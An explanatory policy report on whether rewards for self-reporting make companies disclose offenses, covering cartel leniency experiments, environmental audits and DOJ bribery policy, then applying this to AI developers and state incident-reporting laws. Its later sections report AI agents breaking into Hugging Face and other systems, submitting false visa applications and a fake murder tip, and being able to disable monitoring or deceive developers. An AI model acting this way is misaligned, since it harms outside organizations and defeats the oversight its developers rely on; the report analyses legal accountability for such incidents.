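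He also found no increase in how long the detected cartels had lasted. Theory predicts a temporary increase if leniency works, because the weakest cartels collapse first and leave the longer-lived ones to be discovered. The lack of an increase suggests that the 1996 program deterred few cartels. The 2002 revision, which set out more clearly how to earn full immunity, did better. Hoang and colleagues (2014) studied all the cartel cases that the Commission decided between 2000 and 2011 and found that self-reports increased.

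In *Delays in Leniency Application*, Sokol describes a study by Jun Zhou and Dennis Gärtner of 16 years of Commission decisions. It found that companies often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. Such a report helps the authorities punish the other members and helps victims claim compensation, but it comes too late to stop the cartel's harm.

Applications have since fallen sharply, dropping by 58% between 2015 and 2021 across the jurisdictions of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, according to its report *The future of leniency programmes* (2023). Cartels may have become rarer, but Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in 2021 that only someone with a very hopeful view of human nature could believe they were nearly gone.

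One suggested cause of the European decline is a 2014 EU directive that made confessing riskier by making it easier for victims to sue cartel members. Catarina Marvão and Giancarlo Spagnolo instead blame the Commission for giving discounts to too many members of the same cartel, which gives companies less reason to hurry.

European data can't show which explanation is right. The Commission decides only a few cartel cases a year, and studies often reuse the same ones. The reforms also took effect in all member states at once, so researchers usually can't compare these states with similar countries that had no reform.

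### Leniency in the laboratory

Experiments avoid these problems because the researcher can see every cartel, including those the authorities would have missed, and can assign the rules at random. *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs* (Hinloopen and Soetevent, 2008) found that leniency led to fewer cartels and made the remaining ones less successful at raising prices.

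Hinloopen and Soetevent put students at the University of Amsterdam into 52 groups of three. Each student played a company and chose a price in at least 20 rounds, and the cheapest seller won the market. In most groups, members could discuss prices first if all three agreed to, which counted as forming a cartel. Some groups could do this without penalty. In others, the authorities had a 15% chance each round of detecting a cartel and fining each member 10% of its revenue. In the leniency groups, the first member to report a cartel paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid in full.

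In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) ran a larger experiment in which 390 people in Stockholm and Rome played in pairs. The payoffs show why leniency destabilizes a cartel. Two competing sellers earned 100 points each per round, while two sellers who agreed on the best price earned 180 each. A cartel member that undercut its partner could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20. If it also secretly reported the cartel, it avoided the 200-point fine, while the partner paid it and ended up losing 180.

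In some sessions, a member who was the only one to report also received the partner's fine as a reward, which raised the gain from betrayal to 496 points.

| Rules | Hinloopen and Soetevent: rounds with price talks | Bigoni and colleagues: rounds with a live cartel | Bigoni and colleagues: chance per round that a member reports a live cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels are legal | 47% | 96% | Reporting not possible |
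| Fines only | 27% | 58% | 9% |
| Fines and leniency | 13% | 26% | 51% |
| Fines, leniency and a reward | Not tested | 23% | 94% |

In both experiments, leniency roughly halved the number of cartels compared with fines alone. In the larger experiment, pairs immediately re-formed close to 40% of exposed cartels when there were only fines, but almost never re-formed a cartel that one member had reported under leniency.

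Bigoni and colleagues found that fines alone raised average prices above the level without any cartel law, partly because some cartel members reported a partner to punish it for cheating, even though they had to pay the fine too. Leniency lowered prices again, but not significantly below the level without a law, because the surviving cartels were more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when the person who reported received a reward.

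Students risking a few euros are a poor substitute for executives who may go to prison, and the experiments left out lawsuits, lawyers and dismissals. The results also depend on the setting. Leniency had less effect when Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek let people talk freely instead of only exchanging prices, and Hinloopen and colleagues found it ineffective in standard auctions. Still, random assignment in the experiments rules out some other change as the cause, and their results match Miller's finding that immunity produces more confessions and fewer cartels.

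### Environmental violations

The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy is the closest real test of rewarding companies for looking for their own violations. The agency takes back the money a company saved by breaking a rule and adds a penalty based on the violation's seriousness. When a company discloses a violation, the policy waives the added penalty if the company found the violation through systematic auditing and reduces it by 75% if not. In 2000 the agency extended the disclosure deadline from 10 days to 21.

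Suppose a factory saved $1 million by violating a permit and faces a gravity penalty of $2 million.

| How the violation comes to light | Payment | Reporting pays if the chance of getting caught exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The agency finds it | $3m | Not applicable |
| The factory finds it by chance and reports it | $1.5m | 50% |
| The factory finds it through systematic auditing and reports it | $1m | 33% |

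Companies have disclosed many violations under the policy, and the agency has cited this record as a success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared these violations with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and was more likely to involve a failure to file or keep records than an illegal emission.

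This has several possible explanations. Audits may be better at finding missing paperwork than pollution. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, so some of the worst cases can't appear among the disclosures. Or companies may report small violations and keep quiet about large ones, which would cost more to repair and attract more lawsuits. Pfaff and Sanchirico's comparison can't separate these explanations, but it shows that the number of disclosures is a poor measure of the harm they prevent.

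In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested what leads a facility to disclose violations. They linked Audit Policy disclosures to records of inspections and other enforcement to estimate which facilities were more likely to report. Facilities reported more often if they had recently faced enforcement or if the law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed. The immunity finding supports the idea that a larger reward brings in more reports.

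Neither factor was assigned at random. Inspectors tend to visit facilities they suspect, and those facilities may have more violations to disclose. Places that grant immunity may also differ from others in how they treat industry.

A company may also report to avoid later inspections, not only to reduce its penalty. Sarah Stafford's *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007) used US data on hazardous waste and found that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later. Facilities with poor records gained more from this. She warned that facilities may therefore disclose strategically to reduce future enforcement. For instance, a factory could report a missing form, avoid inspection for several years, and hide a leak during that time.

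In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted attention away from facilities that reported themselves. Those facilities went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance compared with similar facilities that had not reported, so the lighter treatment appeared justified on average. Because the facilities chose to report, some of the improvement may have come from managers who had already decided to clean up.

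### Bribery and false accounts

Studies of corporate financial crime mostly examine whether companies that report their own offenses pay less. The answer matters for reporting because companies and their lawyers look at past settlements when they decide what a promise of leniency is worth.

Rebecca Files's *SEC Enforcement: Does Forthright Disclosure and Cooperation Really Matter?* (2012) examined how the Securities and Exchange Commission treated companies that had corrected their published accounts. It compared them by how openly they disclosed the problem and how fully they cooperated. Cooperation was associated with a higher chance of a sanction, perhaps because it strengthened the agency's case. Among sanctioned companies, cooperation and open disclosure were both associated with lower monetary penalties.

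The two effects work against each other. In a hypothetical case where cooperation cuts a $100 million penalty to $60 million but doubles the chance of a sanction from 10% to 20%, the expected penalty rises from $10 million to $12 million. Files's findings may overstate the risk of cooperating, though, because companies with serious problems have more reason to cooperate.

Research on foreign bribery found even less sign of a reward. *Foreign Affairs and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2014), by Stephen Choi and Kevin Davis, analyzed US cases resolved between 2004 and 2011. It controlled for factors such as bribe size and did not find that voluntary disclosure clearly reduced the total penalty. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied enforcement actions going back to 1978 and also found no clear discount for companies that reported themselves.

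Like the sentencing statistics, these studies probably understate the benefit of reporting because they leave out the companies that prosecutors let go. Suppose ten companies report similar bribes. Prosecutors drop six cases, and the other four pay as much as companies that prosecutors caught. A study of settlements would find no discount, even though the ten companies paid 60% less on average. The studies also predate the Justice Department's April 2016 pilot program for companies that disclosed foreign bribery.

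### The department's own counts

The Justice Department has occasionally said how many companies came forward. In November 2017 Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, said that the unit handling foreign bribery had received 30 voluntary disclosures in the 18 months after the April 2016 pilot began, up from 18 in the 18 months before.

That is an increase of two-thirds, but the numbers are small. If the true rate of disclosure had not changed and each report were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in nine. The department also began hiring more bribery prosecutors when it announced the pilot, so companies may have reported because they thought they were more likely to get caught.

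Rosenstein added that prosecutors had reached criminal settlements with companies in 17 bribery cases since 2016, and that only two of those cases began with a disclosure under the pilot. Another seven companies received declinations under the pilot, so counting only settlements would miss most of the successful reports.

In January 2023 the Criminal Division extended its policy to all the corporate crimes it handles and increased the discounts. In March 2024 Nicole Argentieri, then acting head of the division, said it had received nearly twice as many disclosures in 2023 as in 2021. She did not give the underlying numbers, and the pandemic may have lowered the count for 2021.

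The new discounts did make reporting more attractive. Andrews and colleagues explain that under the 2016 pilot, companies that reported but did not get a declination could earn up to 50% off the low end of the guidelines fine, and companies that did not report could earn up to 25%. The 2023 policy raised these limits to 75% and 50%. The table applies the largest discounts to a $100 million fine and leaves out the profits that a company must give up whether or not it reports.

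| Policy | Reports but misses a declination | Cooperates only when caught | Reporting pays if the chance of getting caught exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $50m | $75m | 67% |
| 2023 | $25m | $50m | 50% |

According to Andrews and colleagues, no company that failed to make a timely and voluntary report received the full 50% in a foreign bribery case under the 2023 policy. Albemarle and the aviation company AAR each received 45%. At that rate, the threshold in the second row would be about 45%.

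The department does not appear to have published a comparable count for the period after May 2025, when it replaced a presumption that it would decline prosecution with a promise to do so. The effect of that change will be hard to isolate from those of two earlier ones. The whistleblower pilot, which had begun nine months before, gave companies more reason to report. The president's suspension of enforcement of the foreign bribery law in February 2025 gave companies that had paid bribes abroad less reason to report.

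The counts and the antitrust and environmental studies are all consistent with rewards increasing reporting, but the size of the effect outside antitrust is unknown. A better test would compare crimes covered by a new reward with similar crimes that it left out. The department could make this possible by publishing the number of disclosures each year by type of offense.

### Do rewards make companies look?

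Almost none of this research measures how much companies search for their own offenses. Cartel members, or at least the employees who fix the prices, already know about the cartel, so a promise of immunity can persuade them to confess without an audit. In the laboratory, every participant knew whether they had joined a cartel. The strongest evidence on reporting therefore doesn't show how rewards affect companies that would have to search to find anything to report.

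The Audit Policy offers an extra reward for systematic auditing, but the number of disclosures doesn't show how many audits the reward caused. A company that audited for other reasons, such as a planned sale of a factory, could also claim the full waiver. The minor violations that Pfaff and Sanchirico found suggest companies either weren't looking for serious ones or weren't reporting them.

Short and Toffel came closer to the question in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and asked when those that had promised to police themselves really improved. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely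 to do so.

This fits the theory that a reward for reporting gives companies little reason to search for offenses unless ignorance is also risky. It also suggests that a manager who starts auditing only to escape a threatened penalty may do as little as possible, while one who volunteers may care about what the audit finds. The economic model leaves out this limit on what threats can achieve.

To learn whether rewards make companies search harder for their own offenses, researchers would need to count audits before and after a change in the reward, compare eligible companies with ineligible ones, and know what the audits covered. Without such data, the claim that declinations encourage companies to monitor themselves rests on theory, and the theory predicts that many companies will still prefer not to know about their offenses.

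### Do rewards work without a threat of detection?

In the basic model, no discount will get a company to report an offense that only it knows about unless there is some chance of detection. The environmental evidence is consistent with this. Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose than rarely inspected ones, and Short and Toffel found more disclosures after recent enforcement.

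Cartels are different because each member can expose the others. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) varied the fine and the chance that the authorities would detect a cartel. Some sessions had a fine of 200 points and a 10% chance of detection, and others had a fine of 1,000 points and a 2% chance, so the expected fine was 20 points in both. A third version kept the 1,000-point fine but reduced the authorities' chance of detection to zero, so only a member could expose the cartel.

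The high fine still deterred people from forming cartels when the authorities never detected any, and it deterred them much more when leniency was available. People feared that a partner would betray them and leave them with the fine. With leniency, they reacted less to changes in the authorities' chance of detection than under fines alone.

Bigoni and colleagues think the result may extend to corruption and financial fraud, which often need several participants. It applies best where one participant's immunity leaves the others facing punishment. A company that bribes an official, or uses an agent to do it, has a partner who might confess. A company that hides a defect in its product has no outside partner, although its employees may turn it in.

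In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard Powers Delivers Remarks*, Powers lists severe sanctions, a heightened fear of detection, and predictable policies as the three essentials of antitrust leniency. Severe sanctions seem to matter in Europe as well. Juan Luis Jiménez and colleagues studied 132 cartels that the European Commission penalized between 1996 and 2020, and found that members were more likely to report when they expected higher fines, except ringleaders, who were less likely to report.

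A successful program can also weaken the threat of detection it depends on, because investigators who are busy with confessions have less time to look for cartels that nobody has reported. Hinloopen and colleagues cite theoretical work by Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang showing that leniency can backfire in this way when fines are low.

Companies also consider which crimes prosecutors prioritize. According to Andrews and colleagues, a company that finds a technical violation outside the Justice Department's current priorities may be comfortable not reporting it. In June 2025, for example, the department told prosecutors handling foreign bribery to focus on serious misconduct rather than routine business courtesies. A company that stays silent for this reason still risks prosecution, because a later administration may change the priorities before the time limit for prosecution runs out.

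## Would an AI company that reports a dangerous finding qualify for these rewards?

That depends mainly on whether the finding involves a crime. A dangerous finding is a test result or incident showing that an AI system can do, or has done, serious harm, whether or not anyone broke a law. Under the Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP), federal prosecutors promise only to decline charges for what the Department of Justice calls "criminal conduct."

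The table applies this promise to four things an AI developer might find. Only the past offense fits the policy squarely.

| What the developer finds | Is it a crime? | What the CEP offers | Who else may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test shows that a model could help someone build a weapon | No | Nothing, because there is no charge to decline | Victims, if someone later uses the model to do harm |
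| An AI agent enters another organization's computers during a test, though no employee intended it | Doubtful, because federal hacking law requires intent | A declination, if there was a crime at all | The organization it entered, consumer protection agencies and states |
| An audit uncovers a past offense, such as an illegal export or a lie to investors | Yes | A declination on the usual terms | Export agencies, the SEC and shareholders |
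| A product already in use has a known hazard | Usually not | Little, unless the company lied about the hazard | Customers, consumer protection agencies and states |

### A test result that breaks no law

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and learns that it could help someone build a biological weapon. Building a model with that ability isn't in itself a federal crime, so prosecutors have no case to decline. The other rewards wouldn't apply either, because a US judge can reduce a company's fine only after a conviction, and British prosecutors can offer a deferred prosecution agreement only for an offense on their list.

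Reporting the result doesn't protect the developer later, because a declination covers only past conduct. If the developer releases the model and someone uses it in an attack, the victims can cite the test to show that the developer knew of the danger.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 2% chance that someone uses the model to cause a disaster. The developer would then owe $1 billion in damages if it had never tested for the danger, and $1.5 billion if a test had revealed it. Finding the danger therefore raises its expected damages from $20 million to $30 million. These are civil damages, not a criminal fine, so prosecutors can't reduce the extra $10 million.

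The developer can remove the penalty by acting on the result. If new safeguards cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to below about 1.3%, its expected bill falls below $20 million, not counting the cost of the safeguards. As with the heaters, a company loses the most from learning of a danger when it can't or won't fix it.

### An AI agent that enters outside computers

AI agents are programs that use AI models and tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, generally requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission. For some offenses, prosecutors need to show only that the intruder was reckless about the damage, or that damage occurred, but the entry must still be intentional.

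Courts treat an employee's intent as the company's, but they have no settled rule for treating a program's goals that way. Prosecutors would probably have to find a person at the company who intended the break-in. An engineer who told the agents to attack an outside target would meet that requirement, and a supervisor who saw an attack under way and let it continue might also meet it.

Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts think any criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden, citing the lack of evidence that developers designed their models to hack other networks. OpenAI has described its agents as able to "take dangerous actions that no human directed," according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

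Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer and deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that the developer is like a tiger owner who didn't lock the cage, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. This is a good argument for making developers pay for the harm their agents do. But it describes recklessness or negligence, which can be enough to win a civil suit without meeting the hacking law's requirement of intent.

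Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to "AI agent operators," according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. If more break-ins by AI agents became crimes, developers that reported them could earn declinations. But discovering a break-in would also become riskier for the developer, so prosecutors would have a larger knowledge penalty to reduce.

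Under present law, a developer that isn't sure whether it committed a crime can report the break-in to prosecutors as a precaution. Suppose prosecutors have a 5% chance of proving that an employee intended the break-in, and the fine would be $20 million. Even if the authorities were certain to learn of it without a report, a declination would save the developer only $1 million on average, plus the value of avoiding a possible conviction. Qualifying also costs little, since a test usually earns no profit to give up and the developer may owe the victim compensation anyway. The larger risk is that prosecutors share the report with civil and regulatory lawyers.

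Some of the CEP's conditions are hard to apply to these incidents. If the agents acted on their own, the company may have nobody to identify or discipline, and the agents' activity logs may be better evidence than interviews with staff. The requirement to fix root causes is easier to apply, and could mean retraining a model or isolating its tests more securely.

### An offense in the company's past

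An AI developer that finds an ordinary corporate crime is in the same position as any other company. Suppose an audit shows that its sales staff shipped restricted computer chips to a foreign customer without the required license, earning the company a $6 million profit. If the company meets the CEP's four conditions, it gives up the $6 million and pays no criminal fine. Export regulators can still fine it, as they fined Bosch.

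A company can also qualify by reporting that it lied to investors about a dangerous finding. Suppose a developer's security team records three cases in which AI agents broke into outside computers. An executive who knows this then tells investors that it has never happened, and the company raises $2 billion. The break-ins may not be crimes, but the statement could be securities fraud. If the company reports the fraud, prosecutors may decline to charge the company, but it must compensate the investors, which could cost far more than the fine it avoids.

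Developers are making more statements of this kind as they seek money from the public. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its planned share sale that AI agents create significant and unpredictable legal risks, according to 24 Chasa's *САЩ започна разследване срещу OpenAI и Anthropic*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters. A candid warning helps protect a company from claims that it misled investors. Preparing one also gives the company a reason to find out what its agents have done.

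The CEP therefore offers more to a developer that lied about a danger than to one that reported it honestly. The honest developer has no criminal charge to fear, but it still faces the lawsuits, which the policy does not address.

### A known hazard in a released product

At least eight states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, claiming that the chatbot hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to hurt or kill themselves or others (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product and will keep improving it. British Columbia, Canada, has also sued the company over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the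 public*, 2026).

A federal decision not to prosecute would not end any of these cases. If a developer discovers that its chatbot encourages some users to harm themselves and reports this to the Justice Department, the report may give plaintiffs evidence of what the company knew and when. The company probably would not have faced a criminal fine anyway. Warning users and repairing the product would do more than the report to limit what the company owes.

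Prosecutors could become involved if the company deceived people about the hazard. An executive who knowingly makes a false safety claim to sell the chatbot to schools may be committing fraud. The CEP would then apply to the fraud, but the injured users could still sue over the hazard.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered or misused outside systems. In the first major case, OpenAI announced on July 21 that during a cybersecurity test its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI published a fuller report on August 26.

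OpenAI has disclosed four other incidents. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website, according to TecnoAndroid's *FTC indaga su OpenAI e Anthropic*. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. OpenAI says it has notified the affected organizations.

After OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic said that its own models had hacked three organizations during tests. Tucker also names Meta among the companies that have made disclosures.

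In October, Anthropic reported incidents involving government websites. A model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. The police filed the message as spam, and it never reached investigators. A model also submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

Anthropic found these incidents in late September, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish account of reporting by Axios. The company told the State Department about the visa applications on October 8 and published a report the next day (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Anthropic therefore reported the first application about five months after it was submitted, and hadn't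 noticed it for most of that time. A stronger reward for reporting would have shortened only the last two weeks or so of that delay.

Telling the public, the victim or the State Department would not by itself count as voluntary self-disclosure, because the CEP requires a report to the Justice Department.

### How governments responded

Most of the known investigations are civil or congressional.

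| Authority | Date in 2026 | Action | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama attorney general | August | Subpoena to OpenAI | Civil |
| Members of a Senate subcommittee | September 9 | Letters to OpenAI's chief executive | Congressional |
| California attorney general | September 30 and November 16 | Subpoena, then lawsuit against OpenAI | Civil |
| Federal Trade Commission | October 14 | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Civil |
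| Delaware Department of Justice | By November 2 | Subpoena to OpenAI | Investigation |
| Arizona attorney general | November 18 | Investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies | Criminal |

Alabama is examining whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Senator Hawley called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Florida's attorney general has gone further by asking a court to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). Delaware issued a subpoena a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of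 OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, was investigating both companies by September 30. According to 24 Chasa, an FTC official told Reuters that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had been worried about AI companies before the Hugging Face hack, and that the hack added urgency and influenced the decision to act. The official did not cite OpenAI's decision to disclose the hack as a reason.

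Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas demand documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also planned to question leaders of METR, a research organization that both developers had used for independent investigations of incidents. A developer that commissions an outside investigation should expect regulators to ask the investigators what they found.

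California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows most clearly how a developer's own findings can count against it. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the larger figure came from OpenAI and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that its agents could disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

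OpenAI could give investigators this number only because it had reviewed what its agents did. A developer that never checked would have had fewer incidents to count. But not checking would also have been risky, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to monitor its experiments adequately as well. OpenAI also could not have relied on staying silent in July, because Hugging Face could detect and report the intrusion itself. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

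California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. It could instead count violations another way, such as by the number of people who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost the company much more. The court has not ruled on any of these claims.

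Arizona's case is the first in the table that could lead to criminal charges. Attorney General Kris Mayes announced that her office was conducting a criminal investigation into the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents," as quoted in NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She did not name the banks or the other AI companies. Her office is considering violations of Arizona law, which the CEP doesn't cover, so Arizona could prosecute a developer even if federal prosecutors declined to charge it over the same events.

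The open investigations also make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a declination. Both companies have probably missed the deadline for voluntary self-disclosure of any incident the FTC's subpoenas cover, unless they had already told the Justice Department about it. If one of those incidents turned out to be a crime, the company could normally expect, at best, to be treated as a near miss.

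### When another law already requires a report

A state law may require a developer to report certain incidents to the state's emergency office. Under the CEP's terms, that duty doesn't stop a disclosure to the Justice Department from counting as voluntary, because the policy excludes only reports that a company already owed to the department.

US Attorney's Offices used to apply a broader exclusion. Under their policy before the CEP, a disclosure was not voluntary if a regulation or contract required it, according to Charles River Associates' *US Attorney's Office Corporate Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*. The CEP replaced that policy, and the change supports the narrower reading. Some doubt remains because the department's general charging principles still contain the broader exclusion.

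A developer that relies on the narrower wording still has to report separately to federal prosecutors. If it tells the state first, state officials may tell the Justice Department about the incident before the company does. Sending both reports on the same day is safest.

A new federal duty to report could change the answer. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, said that companies must report and repair such incidents as a national security obligation. It named no penalties and said it expected full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement. The statement's legal force is unclear because Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, was still discussing mandatory reporting as an option a week later (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

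The effect of a reporting duty on a developer's chance of a declination would depend on who must receive the report. Under the CEP's wording, a duty to notify the task force or the agency whose website an agent misused would leave voluntary status intact. A duty to notify the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, would remove that status for every incident the duty covered. Developers would have to report the most serious incidents but could not earn a declination by doing so, unless the government amended the CEP at the same time. The task force, created on October 4, 2026, has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, or until about February 1, 2027.

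## What must AI developers report by law, and what protection do they get for it?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain dangers, even if nobody has committed a crime. The three state laws keep the reports out of public records, but they don't stop officials from using a report against the developer that sent it, and they offer no lower penalty for reporting. EU law offers slightly more. Reporting deadlines mostly apply to harm that has already happened, so a dangerous test result may reach the authorities later, in a summary, or not at all.

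### What counts as a reportable incident

The state laws share most of their wording. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier developers," meaning those that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds and take effect on January 1, 2027.

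All three states require a developer to report a "critical safety incident," which can take four forms:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

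A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

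Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that must be reported even when nobody has been harmed. A break-in by AI agents that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, as appears true of the 2026 incidents, would require a report only if the agents had also deceived their developer.

The European rules come from the EU AI Act and a Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply with it. The table compares what a developer must do about four kinds of finding.

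| What the developer finds | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A test shows that an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon | No incident report, but large developers must summarize their risk assessments | No incident report, but companies that signed the code give regulators their results before release |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody suffers an injury | No report | Report within 5 days |
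| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, but does no harm | Report, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Report only if it leads to a serious incident |
| The developer loses control of a model and someone dies | Report | Report within 10 days |

Under state law, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. It must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. A developer that finds a model dangerous in testing, and neither releases it nor uses it internally, may not have to report anything to the state. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less doesn't have to provide either summary.

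SB 53's definition of a reportable incident was broader in July 2025, when it covered any unauthorized access to model weights and any loss of control that damaged property or cost someone money, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September, the committee explained, legislators had limited several types of incident to those that actually cause harm. They made this and other changes to address opponents' concerns.

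### The laws compared

The final text of the RAISE Act is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois entries are based on Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European deadlines come from *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff by Kodama and Chen (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
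|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Determination or reasonable belief that one has occurred | Reasonable belief that one has occurred | A serious incident, such as a death or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
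| Can officials use it against the developer? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does reporting lower a penalty? | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule | Not directly |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

How much a developer can gain by not investigating depends partly on when the reporting period starts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so it might delay reporting by putting off a firm conclusion. New York and Illinois make that harder, because their 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. But under all three laws, the period doesn't start merely because the developer should have known, so a developer that never reads its agents' activity logs may never have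 a deadline to meet.

Who receives the reports matters because attorneys general enforce these laws. California's July 2025 draft would have sent incident reports straight to the attorney general. The final version sends them to the emergency office, so the official who can sue the developer no longer receives them first, but the office may forward them to state agencies or the federal government. New York's office must consider forwarding them to the attorney general. In Illinois, the attorney general receives them from the start.

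A journalist or a victim's lawyer can't get an incident report from California or New York through a public records request. The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed has a similar exemption. California's legislators reasoned that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

That limits publication but does not bar the authorities or plaintiffs from using a report against the developer. A victim who sues can still ask the developer for its copy of the report. The three acts give victims no right to sue over a missed report, but they leave existing rights and remedies in place, including ordinary injury claims.

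### What a developer pays for staying silent

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report. The maximum in New York and Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fine depends on how severe the violation is, and none of the laws directs a court to reduce it because the developer reported its own violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

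These amounts are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. In the earlier example of a model that could help cause a disaster, learning of the danger added $10 million to the developer's expected damages. If reporting an incident added that much to a developer's expected costs, the threat of a $1 million fine would not persuade it to report. California's maximum was $10 million before the September 2025 amendments.

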